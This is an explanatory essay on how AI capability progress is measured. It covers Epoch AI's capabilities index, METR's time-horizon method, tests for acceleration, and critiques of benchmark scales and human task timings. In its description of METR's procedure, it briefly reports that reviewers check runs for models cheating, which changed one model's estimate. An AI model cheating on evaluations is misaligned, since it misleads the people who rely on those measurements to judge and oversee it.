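Some sharp rises in a score matter even though the scale is arbitrary. Suppose a company can use an AI agent only if it completes 80% of a certain kind of 20-step job without help. Raising the agent's reliability per step from 95% to 99% raises its success rate on the whole job from 36% to 82%, which is enough for the company to start using it. Reliability per step rose by only four points, but the agent's usefulness to the company changed as abruptly as its score.

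All-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice because partial credit can hide failures. For example, a payment with one wrong digit is a wrong payment. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they knew of no studies on whether people's judgments of quality have thresholds.

A smooth measure is still useful if forecasters can use it to predict when the threshold will be crossed. With the formula for multi-step tasks, a forecaster who knows the reliability per step and the number of steps can calculate when success will pass 80%, provided reliability stays on trend. For most real work, nobody knows either number. In Quanta Magazine (2024), the computer scientist Tianshi Li made a similar point about the research on emergent abilities. Li said it did not explain which metrics would show abrupt improvement, or when, so the abilities were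 still unpredictable in that sense.

This defence covers only thresholds with a known practical meaning, such as the 80% that the company in the example needs. Passing 50% on a set of competition problems has no such meaning. Crossing a threshold is also weak evidence of how fast ability is growing or how far away the next threshold is.

### What a sound test for acceleration needs

Anyone who claims that AI progress has sped up has to say which scale they are using and why equal steps on it should count as equal progress. A useful check is to repeat the analysis on another reasonable scale, such as log-odds instead of percentages. In the first example, the apparent doubling in speed would then disappear.

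The analysis also has to account for the test's ceiling. Suppose errors in the answer key limit the highest honest score to 95%. An analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100% and converts the scores to log-odds will find a slowdown that never happened. If ability starts level with the tasks' difficulty and rises by one log-odds unit a year, the measured gains over the first five years will be 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 units.

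The ceiling a growth model assumes can determine its long-range forecast, regardless of the data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compares several growth curves on METR's task-length data and finds that an S-shaped curve fits best. But that curve assumes progress will level off without another major breakthrough, and a good fit to past results is weak evidence of where a future plateau lies.

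A claim of acceleration also needs a stated breakpoint, the date when the faster trend begins. An analyst who picks the date after looking at the curve can usually find one that makes the later part look steeper. To avoid this, the analyst can fix the date in advance for an independent reason, such as the release of the first reasoning model, or estimate it statistically and include the uncertainty about the date in the result.

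*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks such a procedure with artificial data. The researchers simulated AI models whose capabilities suddenly began to grow twice as fast, while benchmark difficulty rose steadily. Given only the simulated scores, the procedure estimated a breakpoint, fitted a straight trend on each side of it and compared the two slopes. Because the researchers knew the true acceleration, they could examine how much data the procedure needed to detect it.

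Even a real break in the trend may not come from faster improvement in the models themselves. A better harness (the software around a model in a test, such as its tools and memory) can raise the scores of both old and new models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes a way to detect when AI is speeding up its own development, notes that the baseline trend would then need reassessing. Retesting older models with the new harness would show how much of the gain came from the software. A sudden increase in the computing power used for training could also explain a break.

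Finally, the estimated change in speed needs error bars, especially near the ceiling, where converting scores to log-odds magnifies small differences. The corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems. On a test of that size, a model that misses one problem has log-odds of 3.7, and a model that misses two has log-odds of 3.0. In the example where ability rises by one unit a year, that one-problem difference would equal more than eight months of progress.

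## Combining many benchmarks into one capability index

Epoch AI points out that a single benchmark can compare only models whose ability is close to the difficulty of its tasks. To follow progress over several years, researchers have to combine results from easy old tests with results from hard new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a method for doing this. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates one score for each model from many benchmarks.

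### The formula

The method adapts the item response model, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between a system's ability and a task's difficulty. It treats each benchmark as if it were one large task:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability grows, and it is steeper when the benchmark's tasks are closer in difficulty.

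The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then found the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the formula's predictions closest to the actual scores. The calculation did not use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The formula uses a benchmark's average score because results for individual questions are often unavailable. One drawback is that a test's weight depends on how its designers divide it into benchmarks. If they split one test into two similar halves and published both as separate benchmarks, it would count about twice as much, even with the same questions and answers.

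### Linking an old test to a new one

Suppose three models have taken some combination of an old test and a new one.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | 12% |
| Y | 88% | 50% |
| Z | not tested | 88% |

The researchers set the old test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. A model's ability then equals the log-odds of its score on that test, so X's ability is 1 and Y's is 2. Y scores 50% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty equals Y's ability, 2. X is one unit below that difficulty, and its score of 12% has log-odds of −2, so the new test's slope is 2. Z's score of 88% on the new test has log-odds of 2. Dividing by the slope puts Z one unit above the test's difficulty, at an ability of 3. The formula predicts that Z would score 95% on the old test, which it never took.

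This works because both X and Y took both tests. If only X had taken both, the researchers could not separate the new test's difficulty from its slope. X's score of 12% would fit a difficulty of 2 with a slope of 2, or a difficulty of 3 with a slope of 1. Z's ability would be 3 in the first case and 5 in the second, so its lead over X would be either two or four units.

An error in one linking score also affects the estimates for models further along the chain. If Y had scored 90% on the old test instead of 88%, Z's estimated ability would rise from 3 to about 3.4, even though Z's own score had not changed. Using many overlapping models averages out some of these errors, but not a flaw that shifts most of the linking scores in the same direction.

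### What the scores cannot determine

The scores do not determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. The researchers fixed the scale by assigning a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning. The ECI instead fixes the scores of two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as Globaia explains beside its chart of the index. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

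The shape of the curve is also an assumption. When the researchers replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the line fit about as well, accounting for 87% of the variation in scores compared with 86% for the S-curve. The data therefore give little reason to prefer either shape, although the two can imply different distances between the same models.

Difficulty estimates are especially uncertain for the newest benchmarks. Most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat, so a wide range of difficulties would fit the scores about equally well. The researchers think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

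### The frontier since 2024

The table shows some of the models that led the index when they came out.

| Model | Release | ECI | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by definition |
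| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

The last value comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The figures are from more than one edition of the index, and Epoch AI notes that a model's score can shift slightly whenever new results are added. In November 2026 Epoch AI also changed the statistical method to improve the uncertainty estimates (*Our latest work*). By then Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index.

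Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen at a roughly constant 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, o1-mini's five-point interval covers about four months of progress, so the index cannot reliably rank models released within a few months of each other.

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano, with an ECI of 138.8, scored 8% on FrontierMath, and a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142.0 scored 19%. If this difference is typical, a gain of 14 ECI points would take a model from 8% to about 88%. Scores on a benchmark can therefore go from near zero to near the ceiling in about a year while the index rises at a constant rate.

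The index can also contradict popular impressions. Many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts GPT-5 about 1 unit above GPT-4 on its original scale, and GPT-4 about 0.6 above GPT-3. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the total gain harder to notice, but warns that data on GPT-3 are sparse.

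### The acceleration of 2024

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the frontier of the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rates at about 8 points a year before then and 15 after.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had found a similar break, using a procedure that its researchers also tested on simulated data. In the real scores, the rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. That 1.95-fold increase was just short of the twofold increase the researchers had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

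In simulations where progress never sped up, the procedure still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, it would be only about 2.6 times (1 ÷ 0.38) as likely to report one when progress had sped up as when it hadn't. The researchers recommend using the procedure to flag possible accelerations for further study.

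The slower trend before 2024 is also less certain than the faster one after it, because fewer of the earlier models have results on enough benchmarks. Epoch AI advises caution with any ECI estimate from before 2023. When the method's original developers added their own data from before 2023, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.95 times to about 1.7 times.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It compared eight growth curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. It ran this test on four measures: the ECI, METR's task-length measure, a combined mathematics index, and the programming benchmark WeirdML V2.

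Progress had sped up on the first three. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves with continuously accelerating growth predicted almost as well, so the analysts could not establish a precise growth rate, and curves that nearly match over six months can give very different forecasts for five years out.

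WeirdML V2 scores showed no acceleration. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. However, there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily have gone undetected.

Reasoning models are the most common explanation for the break in the ECI, but the first ones came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same problem with METR's measure. The fitted break there falls in February or March 2024, and several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster trend. The fitting method could explain part of the mismatch, because a sudden jump in scores can pull the estimated break to an earlier date if the two trend lines have to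 meet at the breakpoint.

Epoch AI also reports that non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. That figure does not show how fast frontier models would have improved without reasoning models, because once developers had a better method, they had less reason to put their best work into the old one.

### One ability or several

Summarizing a model's ability in one number makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI checked this with rank correlations, which equal 1 when two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Across more than a dozen benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or programming, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The median correlation between a benchmark and the Epoch Capabilities Index was 0.90, although the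 lowest was 0.46.

Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test, so benchmarks with results from many years correlate strongly even if they would rank two models from the same month differently.

The exceptions follow a pattern. In the original study, Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The researchers cite a separate analysis of nearly the same data, in which two components accounted for most of the variation in scores. The first was close to overall capability. The second, which the analysis's author called "Claudiness", combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

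Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) tested the question more formally on 12 benchmarks. Four were economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before seeing the results.

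The structural test used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. Only one factor met a common standard, which is to account for more shared variation than factors in random data usually do. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation. By the rule set in advance, the economic benchmarks did not form their own factor.

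For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and using three factors raised this to 81%. The reduction in error was statistically significant overall and on three of the four economic benchmarks.

The two tests give different results because the structural test requires a stronger effect. In that test, a second factor had to reach a strength of 1.57 to stand out from random data, and it reached only 0.91. The predictive test can detect a much smaller effect, since any consistent reduction in prediction error is enough to pass. So the benchmarks contain some information that a single number doesn't capture, but not enough to identify a second ability with confidence.

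The three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the information they added was not specific to economic work. However, the single average did better than the three factors with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate.

Other studies differ on how many abilities there are. Zhu cites one that found three factors in 29 language models and another that found eight in 60 models. The two studies used different tests and different rules for deciding when a factor counts, so the number of factors depends partly on the analyst's choices.

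Zhu made a more detailed check in a study of AI prices that puts models on a single capability scale similar to the ECI. For each of the five benchmarks with readable records of individual questions, Zhu estimated models' abilities from that benchmark's questions alone and compared the resulting ranking with the overall scale. The median rank correlation was 0.728, and three of the five correlations reached 0.7. The correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.098, so the overall score was almost useless for predicting which model did better on them.

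### What a common factor can mean

Even a dominant common factor may not be a general ability. Suppose programming and geography require unrelated skills, but developers improve their models at both every year. Across several years of models, the two scores would be strongly correlated, and factor analysis would find one common factor. Yet training a model to program would not improve its geography. The factor would summarize past results accurately, but it would not predict progress in a skill that developers ignored.

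Zhu's results are partly consistent with this explanation. A model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu removed the release-date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share of common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. A large common factor remained, so date is probably not the whole explanation. The drop is very uncertain, with an interval from a 5-point increase to a 33-point decrease.

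Adjusting for release date also removes some real improvement, because newer models have better training methods and data. Models from the same month can still differ in how much money and computing power went into them, and a common factor among them could reflect those differences. The cause of the common factor may not matter much for predicting how future models will score on similar tests, as long as developers keep improving the same skills, but it matters a great deal for predicting abilities that nobody has tested.

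Another objection is that the index draws on too narrow a range of work. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Epoch AI warns that AI progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

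The original researchers tested how much the choice of benchmarks mattered by fitting the index 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 using all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. This shows that no small group of benchmarks produces the trend. But every selection came from the same pool, so the test can't show how the trend would change if the pool included more kinds of work. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI.

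Whether the trend is straight also depends on the scale. The original researchers found that task length grows exponentially as ability rises, so progress that forms a straight line when measured in ability forms a steep curve when measured in task length.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ. Going from an IQ of 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, because the statistical model determines the spacing between scores. The essay adds that a shared measurement problem could explain why both the ECI and METR's measure sped up in 2024, in which case their agreement would not independently confirm the acceleration.

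Zhu's price study shows that the spacing between models on a capability scale can change even when their ranking barely does. Zhu removed six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data and re-estimated the scale. The new ranking was almost identical to the old one, with a correlation of 0.998. But one estimate of how fast prices were falling for models of equal capability dropped from about 59% a year to 32%, and the relationship between capability and price weakened by about half. Under the statistical treatment Zhu had chosen in advance, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance.

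### Extending the line to 2028

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* projects that frontier models would reach an ability of about 4.4 by October 2028 if they improve by 0.55 units a year. GPT-5 is at 2.65, so the gain would be roughly three times the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The paper calls this forecast naive because it ignores what drives progress. Slower growth in computing power could lower the rate, and AI systems that help with AI research could raise it.

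They also tested the method on past data, deliberately choosing a difficult cutoff at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models came out. A straight line through the data available then would have slightly underestimated scores over the following year, when every new leader was a reasoning model.

Including data from before 2023 increased the error. It also lowered the estimated rate to 0.42 units a year and the forecast for 2028 to about 3.8. The two forecasts differ by about a year of progress at the faster rate, entirely because of the choice of starting date.

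In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimated growth at 15.5 ECI points a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 13 to 18. Starting from Gemini 3 Pro's 154 in November 2025, that rate predicts a score of about 166 in early September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The trend held for those ten months, but two models' scores are a weak test of a forecast three years ahead.

A forecast in index points also has to be translated into what AI systems could do. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, tries to do this by using four scores instead of one and placing groups of people on the same scales. On its scale for agentic tasks, which require a model to act over many steps, the best models reached the level of a "skilled generalist" around the summer of 2026. On its scale for fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average person but not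 human experts, whom they would overtake in 2027 and 2028 if the trend stayed linear. In four of ten runs, the fitting process settled on a different solution, which moved these dates by a few months to several years.

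## Measuring progress by the length of tasks

METR's measure, unlike a capability index, uses a familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its estimates, defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

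The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Many short, independent tasks also don't add up to a long one. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task, because 1,000 people could share the work. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

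METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), explaining that it chose length because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. This fits the earlier formula for multi-step tasks, in which a small error rate per step makes most long tasks fail but few short ones.

### How METR calculates a horizon

The calculation has five steps:

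1. **Collect tasks.** The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with a precise goal and a result that a program can score.
2. **Time people on them.** METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
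3. **Run the model.** The model attempts each task six times. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for cheating, which made a large difference to the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.
4. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of task length, and reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.
5. **Fit a trend.** METR plots the logarithm of the 50% horizon against release date for frontier models and draws a straight line through the points.

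For a task of length *t* and a model with a 50% horizon of *H*, the curve in the fourth step is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)))

The slope is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The formula is similar to the one behind the ECI, with *H* in place of ability and *t* in place of difficulty. The ECI infers difficulty from how well AI models score, whereas METR fixes it in advance by timing people.

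The line in the fifth step is

log₂ *H* = starting value + rate × release date

The doubling time is 1 ÷ rate. If the line rises by three doublings a year, for example, the doubling time is four months.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of length, the curve reaches 80% at 1.39 ÷ 0.6 = 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon. Since 2^2.3 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% one. For a model with a 50% horizon of four hours, the curve predicts the following.

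| Time the task takes a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

This model's 80% horizon is 48 minutes, and its 99% horizon would be just over one minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

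The gap is wider for some models than in the example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest METR had measured at the time, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The first is almost 11 times the second, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.4.

The two horizons can therefore suggest different amounts of progress for the same release, even though both come from the same curve. METR (2026) explains, in a note on the measure's limitations, that this curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the top and bottom of the data separately. If a new model does better on the hardest tasks, the whole curve may flatten, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it hasn't become worse at short tasks. For example, if the 50% horizon doubles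 from four hours to eight while the slope drops from 0.6 to 0.4, the 80% horizon falls from 48 minutes to 43. METR would prefer a more flexible curve, but it used this one because it wanted a method that was easy to understand and had treated the 80% figure as something of an afterthought.

A model with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell in advance which tasks the model would always complete would find it much more useful than its average success rate suggests.

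### Estimates since 2025

In March 2025, METR reported that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on the later revision, points out that only six data points supported the faster figure.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to different software, but it attributes most of the changes in the estimates to the new tasks and to chance.

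| Model | Original estimate | Time Horizon 1.1 | Confidence interval in 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

The estimated horizons fell for old models and rose for recent ones, which made the line steeper and the doubling time shorter. If every horizon had risen by the same factor, the doubling time would have stayed the same.

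| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The change is hard to see in the top row because METR reused the old horizons for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. In the other two rows, swapping some of the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. The new estimate for the period since 2023 is just within the original confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This agreement is weaker than it looks because the interval allows for a completely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs.

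In March 2026, METR (2026) made another correction, this time without new tasks. It fixed a mistake in its use of regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. METR warned that such choices in the analysis were mattering more as models came to solve most of the suite.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements of task length and warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement online over the model's result of roughly 16 hours, which METR itself had called noisy.

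On November 20, 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, while models remained weaker on tasks that require judgment. The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, which matches the 109 days that the original suite gave for models since 2024.

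The ECI gives a similar rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. However, the rule comes from models in METR's sample, so this mainly shows that the recent ECI trend is consistent with METR's.

### Noise at the top of the suite

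The clearest problem with the recent estimates is that there are too few tasks that the best models fail. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. This looked like a dramatic acceleration on the chart because the 12-hour estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier.

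The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, a difference of 3.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is about 15 months of progress. METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

The interval is so wide because METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't to estimate its ability. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, METR has little data to fix the upper end of the curve. The 50% point may then be longer than nearly all the tasks, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a handful of failures. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact.

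Including more long tasks makes estimates of a model's time horizon less uncertain. When METR doubled the number of long tasks in January 2026, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The November update extends the suite further. But long tasks are expensive to time, and METR had measured people's times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other 26 lengths were estimates. Adding longer tasks whose lengths are mostly estimated reduces the uncertainty from a small sample but makes it less clear how long the tasks really take.

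Noise in one model's horizon affects the doubling time much less, because the doubling time comes from a line fitted to many models. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were six hours instead of 12, the claim of a sudden jump in February 2026 would no longer hold, but the growth from a few minutes in 2023 to several hours in 2025 would remain. The growth over several years is therefore far better established than any change of pace over a few months. Figures above 16 hours from the 2026 suite are best read as "at least 16 hours".

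### How reliable are the human times?

METR's scale depends on how quickly people complete the tasks. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticizes the sample of people METR timed and the realism of the tasks. The sample matters because the same AI result gives a longer horizon if the people timed are slower.

METR agrees that its human times are probably too long in one respect, because its contractors lack the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs. It therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. Someone who already knew the project could finish sooner. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that a specialist can be up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer. A model's ten-hour horizon could then mean about an hour of a specialist's work.

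METR also averages only successful attempts, which makes the times too short. If half the people who try a task give up and the other half finish in four hours, METR records four hours, although the task would probably take a typical person longer.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on LessWrong on November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much such problems matter. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, but some lengths come from only a few attempts, and METR roughly estimated the lengths of tasks that nobody completed. ErnestScribbler accounted for this uncertainty when recalculating the horizons and doubling times.

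| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Much of this stability follows from the arithmetic. If the human times for short and long tasks are all too long by the same factor, even a factor of ten, every horizon is too long by that factor too. On a logarithmic chart, this shifts the whole line up without making it steeper, so the doubling time stays the same.

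An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, though the available data could not test this. If they did, the recorded times for the longest tasks are shorter than the people who timed the easy ones would have needed. If a tenfold increase in METR's recorded times corresponded to a fifteenfold increase for a person of fixed skill, a measured doubling time of four months would really be about 3.4 months. Correcting this bias would make progress look faster, so it doesn't support the view that METR exaggerates the trend. If the longest tasks instead went to people who lacked the relevant background, the correction would make progress look slower. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

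The reanalysis is recent and comes from a single pseudonymous author, who says AI wrote practically all of the code. The code is public, so others can check it.

### Clean tasks and the 50% bar

Witkin's other criticism is that many jobs consist of tasks that depend on other tasks, on other people and on goals that change along the way. This criticism would stand even if METR had timed everyone perfectly, and Lee makes the same point about AI benchmarks in general. METR says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real paid work and that AI agents did worse on messier ones. It also says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. OpenAI's data show lower success rates on its employees' research tasks than on METR's original suite.

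As with the human times, a constant gap between clean and messy work would lower the horizon without changing the doubling time. If horizons were one-tenth as long on messy tasks, AI would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later, or about one year at 3.6 months per doubling. If models are improving more slowly on messy work, the gap will keep growing, and so will the delay. METR's original suite contains too little messy work to distinguish between these possibilities.

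Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI progress, objects to the 50% threshold and the focus on software. A task counts as within a model's horizon even if half the attempts fail, which is a low standard for most jobs. METR replies that the 80% horizon has grown at much the same rate and that it expects the same of higher levels of reliability. But METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, which weakens this reply. If the curve's slope stays the same from one model to the next, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must double at the same rate. Measuring whether the horizon at high reliability has grown as fast would require many more tasks and a more flexible curve.

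People also fail at some tasks, so a model could be held to their success rate instead. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a LessWrong post, defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. By that definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. This comparison is fairer in principle, but the estimate depends on where a model's success curve crosses the human one. When the two curves have similar slopes, a small error in either moves the crossing a long way.

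METR answers that the pattern isn't confined to software. Its follow-up study found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons themselves were very different. In a response also published by Transformer, Witkin argues that these other measures share METR's flaws and are sometimes worse, since many use guessed task lengths, involve similarly unrealistic tasks, and cover skills on which AI companies train heavily. Results that share sources of error provide less evidence than the same number of independent results would, as with the five saturated benchmarks in the earlier example.

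METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. This supports Marcus's narrower point that a horizon measured on software tasks doesn't apply to work in general. If the horizon in some field were 100 times shorter than in software but grew just as fast, that field would be 6.6 doublings behind. That is a lag of two years if horizons double every 3.6 months, or nearly four years if they double every seven months.

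### Some doublings are harder than others

The time tasks take humans seemed to offer a natural unit that percentage scores lack, because an hour is the same length whichever tasks a designer chooses. But METR also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, which is wrong for part of the range.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without that assumption. He used an item response model with a flexible curve to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes humans. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Outside that range, each doubling of human time added a roughly constant amount of difficulty. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than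 going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's standard method did.

Most of the apparent acceleration of 2024 took place in the flat range below 30 minutes, where a small gain in ability produces a large gain in horizon. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on the new suite, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about an hour, which implies a doubling time of under three months.

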